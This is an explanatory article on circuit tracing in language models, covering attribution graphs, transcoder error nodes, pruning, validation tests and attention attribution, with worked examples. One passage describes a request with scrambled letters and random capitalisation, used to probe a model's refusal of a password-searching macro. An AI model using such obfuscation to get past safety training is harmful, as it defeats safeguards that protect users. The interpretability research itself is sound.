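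### Explaining a feature by its effects

Researchers can also explain a feature by what it does, without referring to earlier features. Williams and colleagues argue that this is essential for understanding any internal part, because its role depends on what it contributes to the behaviour of the whole. Biologists do the same when they say that the heart pumps blood, which supplies the body with oxygen. A researcher might find that the "Polish family" feature raises the logits of "Warsaw" and "Kraków". If the effect passes through later features, tracing it forward also comes to an end, at the logits.

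Still, the feature's effects don't explain why it was active on the Malkowski sentence. To explain that, the researcher has to name what produced the activity. The first premise of the regress argument is therefore right about a feature's activity on a given input, but wrong if it means that nothing else about a feature can be explained.

Different features can also look alike if we consider only their effects. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) imagines one neuron that detects geographical terms and another that detects political terms, both of which make the model more likely to name a country. Their effects could be almost the same on a narrow set of texts, so a researcher would have to look at what activates them to tell them apart.

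Ayonrinde and Jaburi use a test for representations that covers both directions. They adapt it from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. A pattern of activations represents a property only if it meets three conditions:

- It carries information about the property.
- The model uses that information, so removing it makes the model worse at its task.
- By altering the pattern, a researcher can make the model treat an input as having the property when it doesn't.

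The first condition concerns what the pattern responds to, and the other two concern what it does. A feature that meets only the first might be a by-product that the rest of the network does not use.

It can also be hard to tell what produced a feature's activity. A common test is to remove a candidate cause and see what changes. Mueller points out that this can fail when there are several causes. If Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it, removing one rock at a time would suggest that neither broke it.

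Mueller acknowledges that nobody has yet found this exact situation in a large language model. The effects of several causes in these models often add up, so removing any one of them makes a measurable difference. But a related problem is known to occur, in which some attention heads do little until a researcher switches off another head, and then take over its function. A search that removes one head at a time finds the active head but misses its backup.

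### Links that do not add up to a chain

Even if A explains B and B explains C, A may not explain C. The regress argument and the reply to it both depend on assuming that it does. The regress argument assumes that a researcher who has explained C by B has not explained C until they also explain B by A. The reply, that every chain of explanations ends at the tokens, assumes that the tokens explain the output.

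Mueller argues that the kind of dependence researchers test often doesn't carry through a chain of causes. They usually use the philosopher David Lewis's definition, in which an effect depends on a cause if it occurs when the cause does and would not occur otherwise. In an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder, and the survival depends on the ducking. But the survival doesn't depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have survived without it.

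A network can contain the same arrangement. Let A be the boulder, B the ducking and C the survival, with 1 for yes and 0 for no:

B = A

C = 1 + B − A

| | Boulder (A) | Ducking (B) | Survival (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Without the ducking | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Without the boulder | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A affects C by two routes. The route through B adds 1 and the direct route subtracts 1. The residual stream lets influences bypass a layer, so a feature in a transformer can easily have two such routes to a later feature. A trace that includes both routes gives the correct total effect of zero. A researcher makes a mistake by presenting the route through B alone as the reason why A leads to C.

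Sometimes, when C depends on B and B depends on A, C does depend on A. If one billiard ball hits a second, which sinks a third, whether the third sinks depends on the first. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern has worked out conditions that guarantee this. For instance, it is enough that every route from A to C passes through B and that A can bring about every value B can take. The boulder example doesn't meet the first condition because A also affects C directly.

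Mueller expects the conditions to fail for most pairs of parts in a neural network. Many neurons influence B at once, so A alone rarely determines B's value, and the number of routes from A to C grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. All routes pass through the residual stream, but the stream as a whole is too coarse a unit to interpret. Mueller bases this argument on how networks are built and doesn't measure how often dependence fails to carry over in a trained model.

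Mueller argues that the problem in the boulder example also arises in neural networks, even though the example is all-or-nothing and effects in networks come in degrees. A can have a large effect on B, and B on the output, while A has hardly any effect on the output. Researchers also tend to discard any part whose effect falls below a threshold, which again treats effects as all-or-nothing.

Such a threshold can make a chain end too early. Mueller found an example in Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. Given a text with items numbered 1, 2 and 3, the model predicts a 4. Samuel Marks and colleagues had extracted a circuit for this behaviour and found that it combined two mechanisms, one that copies earlier elements of the list and one that promotes the next item in an ordered series. The second mechanism appeared to start at an attention feature in layer 3, which had no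 inputs in the circuit.

The method had searched for parts that affect the model's choice of the next token. Mueller ran it again and changed only the target, which was now the activation of the layer 3 feature itself. This revealed causes that were missing from the original circuit:

| Layer | Numbers | Punctuation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Specific numbers | All commas |
| 1 | Sequences of numbers in any order | Commas in lists of numbers |
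| 2 | Increasing sequences | Commas and items in comma-separated lists of numbers |

The layer 3 feature looked like a stopping point only because of what the method was searching for. The features Mueller found also do simpler jobs the earlier they are in the network, so the longer trace makes progress. It also changed the interpretation of the layer 3 feature, which turned out to respond mainly to numbers and less to other kinds of ordered list.

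This is a single feature in a small model, and Mueller labelled the features by hand. The new circuit also included features for numbers inside citations, perhaps only because the texts contained many citations. Keeping every feature that affects another would soon make circuits unreadable, so Mueller recommends keeping some of them and using more varied texts to decide which. Researchers should also read each link as a claim about only the two parts it connects, and check before making claims about parts further apart.

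Following this advice, we would include the boulder when explaining the hiker's survival. The hiker would have survived without the boulder, but we need it to understand why the hiker ducked.

### How a feature works and why it exists

Someone who asks why a feature responds to Polish surnames might also be asking how the network computes that feature, which no earlier feature would answer. The answer consists of weights, neurons and arithmetic, much as ion channels explain how a neuron fires. It moves to a finer level of detail instead of an earlier layer, and it ends with operations such as addition and multiplication. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that researchers already know essentially everything at this level, which is why knowing it is not enough to understand a network.

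Someone else might want to know why training produced the feature. For example, Bricken and colleagues' calculation for a network with one neuron shows that the neuron came to fire for two tokens instead of one because that gave a lower loss. This explanation doesn't involve any earlier neuron. Similarly, a model might learn a surname feature because surnames are common in its training text and help it predict the words that follow.

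| Question | What the answer names | Where it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Why was the feature active on this sentence? | Earlier features and tokens | The input |
| How does the network compute the feature? | Weights, neurons and arithmetic | Basic operations |
| Why did training produce the feature? | Training text, the loss and the initial weights | The developers' choices and chance |

A researcher can answer any of these questions completely without answering the others. In the Malkowski example, the surname feature's connection to the "Polish family" feature had a strength of 0.2. A backward trace uses this number at every step that involves the two features, but only the history of training can explain why it is 0.2.

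## Tracing one output back to the prompt

Researchers build an attribution graph by repeating the backward step from one output until the trace can go no further, so these graphs show where such traces end in practice. Ameisen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic built them for a small research model with 18 layers and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a more capable commercial model. They started from the method of Dunefsky and colleagues but used a different kind of transcoder, added a correction for its mistakes, and changed how the method discards minor contributions.

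### Features that write to many layers

An ordinary transcoder imitates one MLP layer. A cross-layer transcoder imitates all of them together. Each of its features still responds to the residual stream at a single layer, but it has a separate decoder vector for the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. The imitation of the MLP output at layer ℓ is therefore a sum over the features of that layer and all earlier layers:

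ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(k → ℓ) a(k), for all k ≤ ℓ

Here a(k) lists the feature activations at layer k, and W_dec(k → ℓ) contains their decoder vectors for layer ℓ.

This is useful because transformers repeat some of their work across layers. In many models the values in the residual stream grow from layer to layer, so information from an early layer becomes relatively weaker unless later layers amplify it. With one transcoder per layer, each round of amplification has its own feature. A trace then passes through a series of nearly identical features, like the five "Polish family" features, and each step back only defers the explanation to an earlier feature. A cross-layer transcoder can replace the series with one feature that writes to all the layers involved.

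The largest cross-layer transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which an average of 88 were active per token. Its normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%. A transcoder for Haiku with 30 million features, 235 of them active per token, had an error of 21.7%.

To find out how much such errors matter, Ameisen and colleagues ran a replacement model, which is the 18-layer model with the transcoder in place of every MLP layer. Its most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of a varied set of prompts. The test was hard because it only included tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Errors also build up, since each layer receives inputs distorted by earlier errors. Still, if the replacement model gives a different answer half the time, tracing how it got there reveals little about the original.

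### Making the substitute exact for one prompt

A researcher who wants to explain a particular output therefore repairs the replacement model for that prompt. The original model first processes the prompt, and the researcher records where each attention head attended, the numbers by which layer normalisation divided the residual stream, and the true output of every MLP layer. The repaired version, called the local replacement model, reuses the recorded attention patterns and normalisation factors instead of computing its own. At each layer and token it also adds whatever the transcoder got wrong:

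error = y − ŷ

where y is the true MLP output. With these corrections, the activations and the output match those of the original model exactly.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the match holds only for that prompt, because the corrections are specific to the input. The match is also not evidence that the transcoder has found the right features. Even a transcoder that always output zero would produce a match, since the corrections would supply the whole output of every MLP layer. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point but can diverge from it further away.

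Reusing the attention patterns and normalisation factors makes attention and normalisation linear. An attention head with a fixed pattern copies information from other tokens in fixed proportions, and normalisation with fixed factors only divides by constants. The features' own thresholds are the only nonlinear step left, so the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from everything earlier. The graph takes the attention patterns as given, so it cannot explain them.

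### Nodes and edges

An attribution graph is a diagram of the local replacement model on its prompt. Ameisen and colleagues use four kinds of node:

- Token nodes are the embeddings of the prompt's tokens. They have no inputs.
- Feature nodes are the active features, with a separate node for each token position where a feature is active.
- Error nodes are the corrections, one for each layer and token position. They have outputs but no inputs.
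- Output nodes are the logits of the likeliest next tokens. The graph includes enough of them to cover 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten.

The edge from a source feature s to a target t has the strength

A(s → t) = a(s) · w(s → t)

where a(s) is the activation of the source and w(s → t) is the weight of the connection. The weight adds up every route from the source's decoder vectors to the target's encoder vector that runs along the residual stream or through attention heads, without passing through another feature. For token and error nodes, the embedding or the correction itself takes the place of the activation and the decoder vectors. The target's total input is then

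h(t) = Σ A(s → t), summed over all earlier nodes s

The arithmetic is the same as in the Malkowski example, except that the sum now includes error nodes, which make it exact even where the transcoder fails. An edge can also be negative, which means the source inhibits the target.

### From "DAG" back to the words of a name

One prompt was "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG" at 99.2% probability. The organisation is fictional, so the model has to work out the acronym.

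The trace begins at the output node for "DAG". Its inputs include features that promote exactly this token. Ameisen and colleagues label these features "say DAG", though such labels are interpretations and can be wrong. So far the trace shows little more than that the model wrote "DAG" because features for writing "DAG" were active.

One step back, the "say DAG" features receive input from features that promote parts of the acronym. "Say DA_" promotes tokens that begin with those two letters, while "say D_", "say _A" and "say _G" each promote one letter in the right position. These features receive input from features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", which attention heads carry over from the tokens where those words appear. The trace ends at the tokens themselves, which provide the input to the word features.

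This chain passes the test of simpler jobs because each step back leads to an easier one. Producing a whole acronym is harder than producing one letter in the right place, which is harder than detecting the word "Digital". A reader who follows the whole trace learns how the model put the answer together, even though the last step explains almost nothing on its own.

The diagram that shows these paths clearly is simplified. Three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts and with different capitalisation. For this prompt it only matters that the word starts with D, so Ameisen and colleagues merge the three into a single box, or supernode. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method worked well enough.

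The edges of a single feature are also less tidy than the boxes. These are the five strongest inputs to one of the "say DA_" features, as listed by Ameisen and colleagues:

| Source | Layer | Edge strength |
|---|---|---|
| A feature for "Digital" | 1 | 0.098 |
| A feature for "Analytics" | 1 | 0.083 |
| Error node at the token "N" | 12 | 0.071 |
| A second feature for "Analytics" | 1 | 0.065 |
| A third feature for "Analytics" | 1 | 0.056 |

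The two words account for most of the list, which is consistent with the diagram. But the third-largest input comes from an error node, and the error nodes for layers 13 and 14 add another 0.038 and 0.015, so even in an example that works well, part of the input to an important feature has no known source.

The word "National" has hardly any influence in this graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the attention heads attend, but the graph can't be used to confirm this.

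### A graph small enough to solve by hand

We can use an invented graph with two features to calculate how much of an output a trace explains. The method first takes the absolute value of each edge weight, then rescales the weights so that those entering each node add up to 1.

| Node | Its inputs |
|---|---|
| Output logit | 0.7 from F2, 0.3 from an error node |
| F2 | 0.6 from F1, 0.2 from a token, 0.2 from an error node |
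| F1 | 1.0 from a token |

The strength of a path is the product of its edges. Four paths lead to the logit:

| Path | Strength |
|---|---|
| Token → F1 → F2 → logit | 1.0 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 |
| Token → F2 → logit | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 |
| Error → F2 → logit | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 |
| Error → logit | 0.30 |

Tokens account for 0.42 + 0.14 = 0.56 of the influence on the logit, and error nodes account for the remaining 0.44. The two shares add up to 1 because every backward path ends at either a token or an error node.

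A real graph has far too many paths to list, but a computer can add them up with matrices. If A is the table of rescaled edges, A² contains the strengths of all two-step paths, A³ those of all three-step paths, and so on. The total influence of each node on each other node is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The series stops by itself, because no path can have more steps than the network has layers to pass through.

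This measure of influence ignores signs, so something can have a large influence but no net effect. In the boulder example, the boulder affected the hiker's survival by two routes that cancelled out, so removing it would have changed nothing. Counting both routes as positive, as this measure does, would still give the boulder a large influence.

### How much of the output the features account for

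Ameisen and colleagues grade graphs with two scores. One, the replacement score, is the share of path strength that runs from tokens through features to the output, rather than starting at error nodes. It is 0.56 in the small graph.

The completeness score is an average, over nodes, of the share of each node's inputs that do not come from error nodes. Nodes with more influence on the output get more weight. In the small graph, the shares are 0.7 for the logit, 0.8 for F2 and 1.0 for F1. Relative to a weight of 1 for the logit, F2 has a weight of 0.7 and F1 has 0.42, so the score is about 0.79. This is higher than the replacement score because a path that reaches an error node at its last backward step still counts toward the completeness score for the steps before.

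The following figures are from example graphs for the 18-layer model, with 10 million features of each kind. The scores come from one prompt and the path lengths from another.

| | Cross-layer transcoder | Per-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Average path length | 2.3 | 3.7 |

Cross-layer and per-layer transcoders lose about the same share of input to errors at each step, but per-layer transcoders need more steps. As a rough calculation, if 80% of the input survives each backward step with cross-layer transcoders, about 60% survives 2.3 steps. If 78% survives each step with per-layer transcoders, about 40% survives 3.7 steps. These results are close to the replacement scores, though that may be partly luck because the path lengths come from a different prompt. A trace with many steps can lose most of the output to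 errors even when each step looks good. Averaged over a larger set of prompts, switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders also improved the scores more than anything else Ameisen and colleagues tried, including adding features.

Neither score depends on whether anyone understands the features. A graph could have a replacement score of 1 and consist entirely of features that mean nothing to a human reader.

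### Pruning

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues therefore rank the nodes by their influence on the output and keep the top nodes that together account for about 80% of the total influence. They then remove weak edges in a similar way, keeping about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges.

They describe the 80% threshold as arbitrary. For a graph of another acronym, they tried four settings and counted the removed nodes as errors:

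| Threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

A graph with 27 nodes is much easier to read than one with 236, but it leaves much more unexplained. If F1 were removed from the small invented graph, the 0.42 of influence that reached F2 through it would become unexplained, and the tokens' share would drop from 0.56 to 0.14.

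Some features never enter the graph. To save memory, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* traces the causes of only the 7,500 most influential feature nodes.

### Four places where a trace stops

| Stopping point | Why the trace ends there | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Token | The network has no earlier part | Nothing inside the network |
| Error node | No feature accounts for this part of the MLP output | What the missing part represents and what caused it |
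| Fixed attention pattern | The method copies the pattern from the original run | Why the head attended to that token |
| Pruned node | The researcher removed it or its inputs | Causes that a fuller graph might include |

A token is the only endpoint with nothing further back to find. At the other three, the original network still has earlier causes, but the method cannot reach them or the researcher has chosen not to. Pruning is the easiest of these to undo, since a researcher can lower the threshold and continue. That does not work at an error node, which is a list of numbers without a meaning and has no inputs in the graph, even though it has earlier causes in the network.

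Fixed attention is easier to overlook because it is built into the edge weights, has no node of its own, and doesn't lower either score. A graph can therefore have excellent scores and still miss the decisive part of a calculation, if that part is the choice of where to attend. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to explain attention patterns in terms of pairs of features.

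### When error nodes hide the answer

In some graphs, the errors block the trace completely. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for an office macro that searches for passwords, with the letters of the request scrambled and randomly capitalized. The model refused, and features related to refusal were active at the start of its reply. The trace could not show which part of the request had activated these features, because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

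The refusal suggests that the model had detected something harmful in the scrambled text. The transcoder had learned its features from ordinary text, so its poor performance on a prompt like this is not surprising. This is a serious limitation for studying how people get around a model's safety training, because the prompts that need explaining are often unusual.

The natural remedy is a better transcoder. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for open models, and Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can explore the graphs, has published replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations. One obstacle is that some layers are much harder to imitate than others. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders for Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers. When they allowed 10 active features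 per token in every layer, the transcoder left 5–12% of the variance unexplained in the first few layers, over 40% in layers 15 to 19, and less than 4% in the last layer.

Their own method fixes only the total number of active features, at 360 per token, and lets training determine how many each layer gets. Most layers from 10 to 22 had 12 to 14 active features, and the last layer had fewer than one on average. The method reduced the unexplained variance, averaged over all layers, from 27.64% to 27.07%, and raised both the replacement and the completeness score. A transcoder that used JumpReLU, the original method's type of activation function, left 32.17% of the variance unexplained even with more active features.

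The choice of method matters, but even the best one leaves more than a quarter of the variance unexplained. The errors are largest in the middle layers, where Ameisen and colleagues found many of the more abstract features. A trace from the output towards the tokens has to pass through these layers or bypass them along the residual stream.

Other recent papers report much better figures, but for different models and prompts. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents a software library for training cross-layer transcoders, gives a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), the replacement model for a network with 0.6 billion parameters matched the original on 98.7% of tokens, compared with 50% for the 18-layer model. The 98.7% comes from prompts for specific memory tasks, while Ameisen and colleagues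 chose tokens that their model predicted with low confidence.

The choice of prompts can strongly affect the scores. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports that in its graphs, which use autoencoder features, both scores rose as conversations became longer. The cause is unknown. Longer conversations may spread the computation over more features, or they may reduce the token embeddings' share of the influence. A fair comparison between two transcoders would need the same model and the same prompts, as in the experiments of Zhuo and colleagues.

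Better transcoders make error nodes smaller, but they don't reveal what the remaining ones contain. In the malware example, a researcher would need features for the scrambled words themselves before the trace could continue.

### Is the traced chain the one the model uses?

A graph with no error nodes would trace the output back to the tokens without a gap, but the trace could still be wrong. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that such a graph explains the substitute model first, and the original only if the substitute is faithful to it. Results from the substitute carry over only as far as the two models are alike.

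Researchers usually check a graph by changing a feature in the original model and seeing whether the effects match the graph. For example, a graph for a question whose answer is "Austin" contains a feature for Texas. When researchers suppress this transcoder feature and activate one for California instead, the original model answers "Sacramento".

For the acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the activation of one group of features at a time. Reversing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the "say DA_" features, as expected from the graph. The researchers also held the MLP outputs fixed up to a chosen layer, so that features before that layer could not change in response. In the graph, "Analytics" affects the output mainly through features in layer 13 and later. Its effect should therefore stay steady while the chosen layer is before 13, then shrink as the chosen layer moves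 later and more of those features are kept from changing. The measured effect followed this pattern.

A similar test on an addition problem gave a mixed result. Haiku's graph for 36 + 59 has one pathway for the last digit and another for the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, as expected if the two pathways are separate, and the last digit became 8, as it would for 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the feature for a number ending in 9 should give 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The results support two separate pathways, but not a precise account of how the last-digit pathway responds to suppression.

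These tests are weaker than they seem because, as Ameisen and colleagues explain, they also keep the attention patterns fixed during the tests. The direct effect of one feature on another is almost bound to agree with the graph, since both come from the same fixed weights. If the graph contains the chain A → B → C, suppressing A will weaken B almost automatically, and only the effect on C is a real test. They also usually change several features at once, pick the layer where the effect is largest, and often need to push a feature well below zero to change the output. In the acronym example, reversing "say _A" had only a minor effect on the output until they multiplied its activation by −5.

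Systematic tests avoid some of this selection. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues switched off every feature in the graph, one at a time, and measured how much each later feature changed in the original model. They compared these changes with the influence the graph assigned to each pair of features. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.72. The graph is therefore a good but imprecise guide to which features influence each other.

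Ameisen and colleagues also tested the local replacement model as a whole by making the same change to it and to the original model, then comparing how the activations shifted in later layers. One layer after the change, the shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Over further layers, the directions diverged gradually, but the sizes of the shifts could become badly wrong, especially with larger transcoders. They suspect that the fixed normalisation factors are part of the cause, since in the original model normalisation responds to a change and limits how much it can grow.

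A claim about a feature's effects in the next layer or two is therefore more reliable than a claim about a whole chain. Mueller similarly warns that a chain can be unreliable even if each of its links is reliable. Cross-layer features shorten the chain by counting steps differently, but one of those steps can still span many layers of the original network.

A transcoder can also imitate a layer's outputs well but react differently from the layer when the input changes. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) measured how closely six transcoders for Gemma 3 models matched the original layers' reactions to small input changes. In late layers, the transcoders scored 0.1 to 0.2 lower than the model's own neurons, and nearly all of their match came from features that resembled single neurons. But many neurons have no clear meaning, and Ameisen and colleagues, using their own measures,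 which included how easy the units were to interpret, found that both kinds of transcoder did much better than neurons. A method that makes the parts easier to understand may therefore be worse at reproducing how the layer reacts to changes.

### A loop that disappears from the graph

The features that make cross-layer graphs short can also make them misleading. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the 18-layer model answers "Denmark". With per-layer transcoders, the graph contains a path of length 7 made up of only Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder collapses all of them into features in layer 1.

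If the seven features only pass the same information along, nothing is lost. The graph becomes easier to read, and the trace has fewer links that a missing feature could break. But the per-layer graph also contains a Denmark feature that the Copenhagen features activate, and from then on the Copenhagen and Denmark features keep reinforcing each other. Ameisen and colleagues found no sign of this in the cross-layer graph.

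They say the cross-layer graph is unfaithful to the extent that the original model also contains this loop. The per-layer graph doesn't show whether it does, because that graph also describes a substitute model. To find out, a researcher could suppress the Denmark feature in the original model, let the later layers respond, and check whether the Copenhagen features weaken.

The example suggests that some features in a chain of similar features may do more than pass on the activity of the one before. If they do, removing the repeats is not an improvement.

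### Features that were kept silent

An attribution graph includes only what was active on the prompt, but sometimes the model gives an answer because a feature was not active. In Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues found "can't answer" features that other features suppress when the prompt contains a well-known name. To explain why the model makes up an answer about someone it has no information about, a researcher must find out why the "can't answer" features were inactive.

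The graph leaves out inactive features, even those whose inactivity could affect the answer. Suppose a "can't answer" feature receives 1.0 from the form of the question and −1.5 from a feature for a familiar name. Its total input is −0.5, so it is inactive and gets no node. Without the familiar-name feature, its input would be 1.0 and it could change the answer. Its inactivity has definite causes, just as activity would, but a trace that follows active features back from the output never reaches it.

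A researcher who already suspects that a particular inactive feature matters can add it to the graph, but finding such a feature among tens of millions of others is hard. Ameisen and colleagues compared pairs of prompts, such as one about Michael Jordan and one about an invented Michael Batkin, and looked at features active on at least one prompt, which include any feature inactive on one but active on the other. They also suggest switching off active features one at a time to see which inactive ones become active. Both methods require running the model again, so explaining even a single output can depend on what the model would have done under other conditions.

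## Explaining why attention looks where it does

Because attribution graphs take attention patterns as given, some of them leave out the most important part of the calculation. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from "Sally" features on the earlier "Sally" token directly to the "Sally" logit. This shows that the model wrote "Sally" because it attended to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show why the model attended there.

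Several mechanisms would produce the same edge. The model might attend to the most recent name, or to whatever followed the last "Aunt". If the text then mentioned an Uncle Bob, the first mechanism would lead to "Aunt Bob" and the second to "Aunt Sally". The edge therefore doesn't help a researcher predict what the model would do with a slightly different text.

Kamath and colleagues consider the original graphs useless for many prompts because of this gap. To address it, they use query-key (QK) attribution, which explains why an attention head attended to a particular token, and head loadings, which show which heads carried a given edge.

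### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

An attention head compares the token position it writes to, known as the query position, with each position it could read from, known as a key position. For each pair it computes a score:

score = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k

Here x_q and x_k are the residual stream at the two positions, and W_QK is a fixed matrix that combines the head's query and key weights. The softmax function then turns the scores for all key positions into proportions that add up to 1, and the head reads from each position in that proportion.

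The score is bilinear, which means that it is linear in each position if the other stays fixed. If we write the residual stream at both positions as a sum of parts, we can therefore multiply out the brackets. Kamath and colleagues use sparse autoencoders to divide the stream into active features, a constant bias and an error that the autoencoder failed to reproduce. The result has one term for each combination of a query-side part and a key-side part, and the terms add up exactly to the score. For two features, the term is

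a_i a_j (v_iᵀ W_QK v_j)

where the a's are their activations and the v's their directions. A pair of features contributes nothing unless both are active.

Here is how a score for the Sally prompt might break down, with invented numbers:

| Query side, at the second "Aunt" | Key side, at "Sally" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| "Aunt or uncle" feature, active at 2.0 | "Name of an aunt or uncle" feature, active at 1.5 | 2.0 × 1.5 × 0.8 = 2.4 |
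| Bias | "First name" feature, active at 2.0 | 2.0 × 0.5 = 1.0 |
| "Aunt or uncle" feature, active at 2.0 | Error | 0.6 |
| | Total | 4.0 |

The first row is a specific match between the two positions. The second is a tendency to attend to names regardless of which features are active at the query position. The third is a part of the score that nobody can interpret.

### Finding the heads that carried an edge

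A model has many heads, and most of them have little to do with any particular edge. The loading of head h on an edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

a_s a_t (v_tᵀ O_h V_h v_s) · attention_h

The fixed matrix O_h V_h determines what the head carries over, and attention_h is the proportion of its attention that goes from the target's position to the source's. A head can attend strongly to the source and still have a low loading if what it carries over doesn't affect the target.

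This formula only works for features in adjacent layers. An edge between transcoder features, including those of cross-layer transcoders, can span many layers, and there are too many routes through the heads to check each one. If each layer has 16 heads plus the direct route along the residual stream, there are about 2 trillion routes through ten layers.

Kamath and colleagues therefore switched to features from the residual stream at every layer, training a sparse autoencoder for each layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. Each edge has three parts: one through attention, one through the MLP and one straight along the residual stream. The attention part is a simple sum over the heads of one layer. They also tried two methods that put features on the attention layers instead, but in both, errors accumulated from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graph.

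The switch has two drawbacks. Without transcoders, an effect that passes through an MLP layer is no longer linear, so the researchers estimate it with a gradient, which may be hard to interpret or be accurate only very close to the prompt. Using features at every layer can also bring back the chains of nearly identical features that cross-layer transcoders had removed.

### From "Aunt" to "Sally"

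In the Sally prompt, a few heads carry the edges from the first "Sally" to the features that promote "Sally" at the end. According to their QK attributions, these heads attend to names, especially those of aunts and uncles.

To test this, Kamath and colleagues took the heads with high loadings, roughly 3–10% of all heads, and changed the "name of aunt/uncle" features on the "Sally" token. They made this change only where those heads compute their attention scores, so the heads could still have copied "Sally" if they had attended to it. With the features removed, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and instead predicted common names for aunts. This is good evidence that the features are part of why the heads attend to "Sally".

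A short list of heads may not be a complete explanation. Kamath and colleagues suspect they had to change so many heads because later heads start attending when earlier ones stop. When they kept the attention patterns of all other heads fixed, they needed to change fewer than half as many.

The "Sally" token has a feature for the name of an aunt because a second set of heads copied information to it from the word before, the first "Aunt". Their attention scores come mainly from a "first name" feature at "Sally" and a "title preceding name" feature at "Aunt", which is also active on words like "Mr." Both features depend on little more than the tokens themselves, so the trace has nearly reached the input, with both attention steps explained.

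An attention score rarely depends on a single pair of features. Suppose a text mentions an aunt called Mary Sue and ends in "Aunt Mary", and the model continues with "Sue". Two matches contribute to the attention score between the final "Mary" and the earlier "Sue". A "Mary" feature matches a "token after 'Mary'" feature, and features for the name of an aunt or uncle match at both positions. Kamath and colleagues call even this account a dramatic oversimplification.

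*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool for studying attention heads, traces a less obvious chain. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one of Haiku's heads attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". The pair of features that contributed most to the attention score was an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" and a Zambian feature at "a". An earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and written the Zambian feature at "a".

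The later head seems to respond to places that don't belong together. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", its attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. They also wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one was foreign. In 98% of these, the head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any other city. Its behaviour on ordinary text was less consistent, and they think they have found only part of what it does.

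### Choosing option B

Another prompt is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers "B". The original graph had a direct edge from the "B" token to the "B" logit, which doesn't explain why the model chose that option.

Kamath and colleagues used QK attributions to find that the heads behind this edge respond to a "correct answer" feature on the key side. This feature interacts with the query-side bias, so the heads tend to attend to correct answers by default. It also interacts with a query-side feature that Luger and colleagues describe as active when the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question, and this interaction strengthens the tendency.

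The researchers tested the mechanism by suppressing the "correct answer" features on option B's tokens. In further runs, they also added those features to option A or option C. They report that these experiments validated the mechanism.

From the graph, the "correct answer" feature appears to have been active on 1945 because of two groups of features. Those on the same token represent 1945 as the end of World War II, and those on the question's tokens represent the end of the war. The trace stops there because error nodes hide the inputs from other tokens.

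This is some progress, because a model could also arrive at "B" by preferring the middle option, and the trace is evidence that this one uses a judgement about the answers. But most of the difficulty remains. Once something in the network has marked 1945 as correct, attending to that mark is easy. The hard part is recognising the correct answer, and the trace ends before explaining how the network does that.

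Luger and colleagues later examined one of the answer-selecting heads on a broad sample of text. None of the examples where the head was most active were multiple-choice questions. The head seems to copy whatever the model has marked as relevant, including in dialogues and sentiment classification, with different features for each. The researchers think this is one general behaviour, but they could not describe it precisely enough to test.

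### Checking that a banana is yellow

When a user asks a yes-or-no question about the colour of a banana, Haiku answers "Yes" if the question says yellow and "No" if it says red. Kamath and colleagues expected the model to work out the banana's colour first and then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence that it does.

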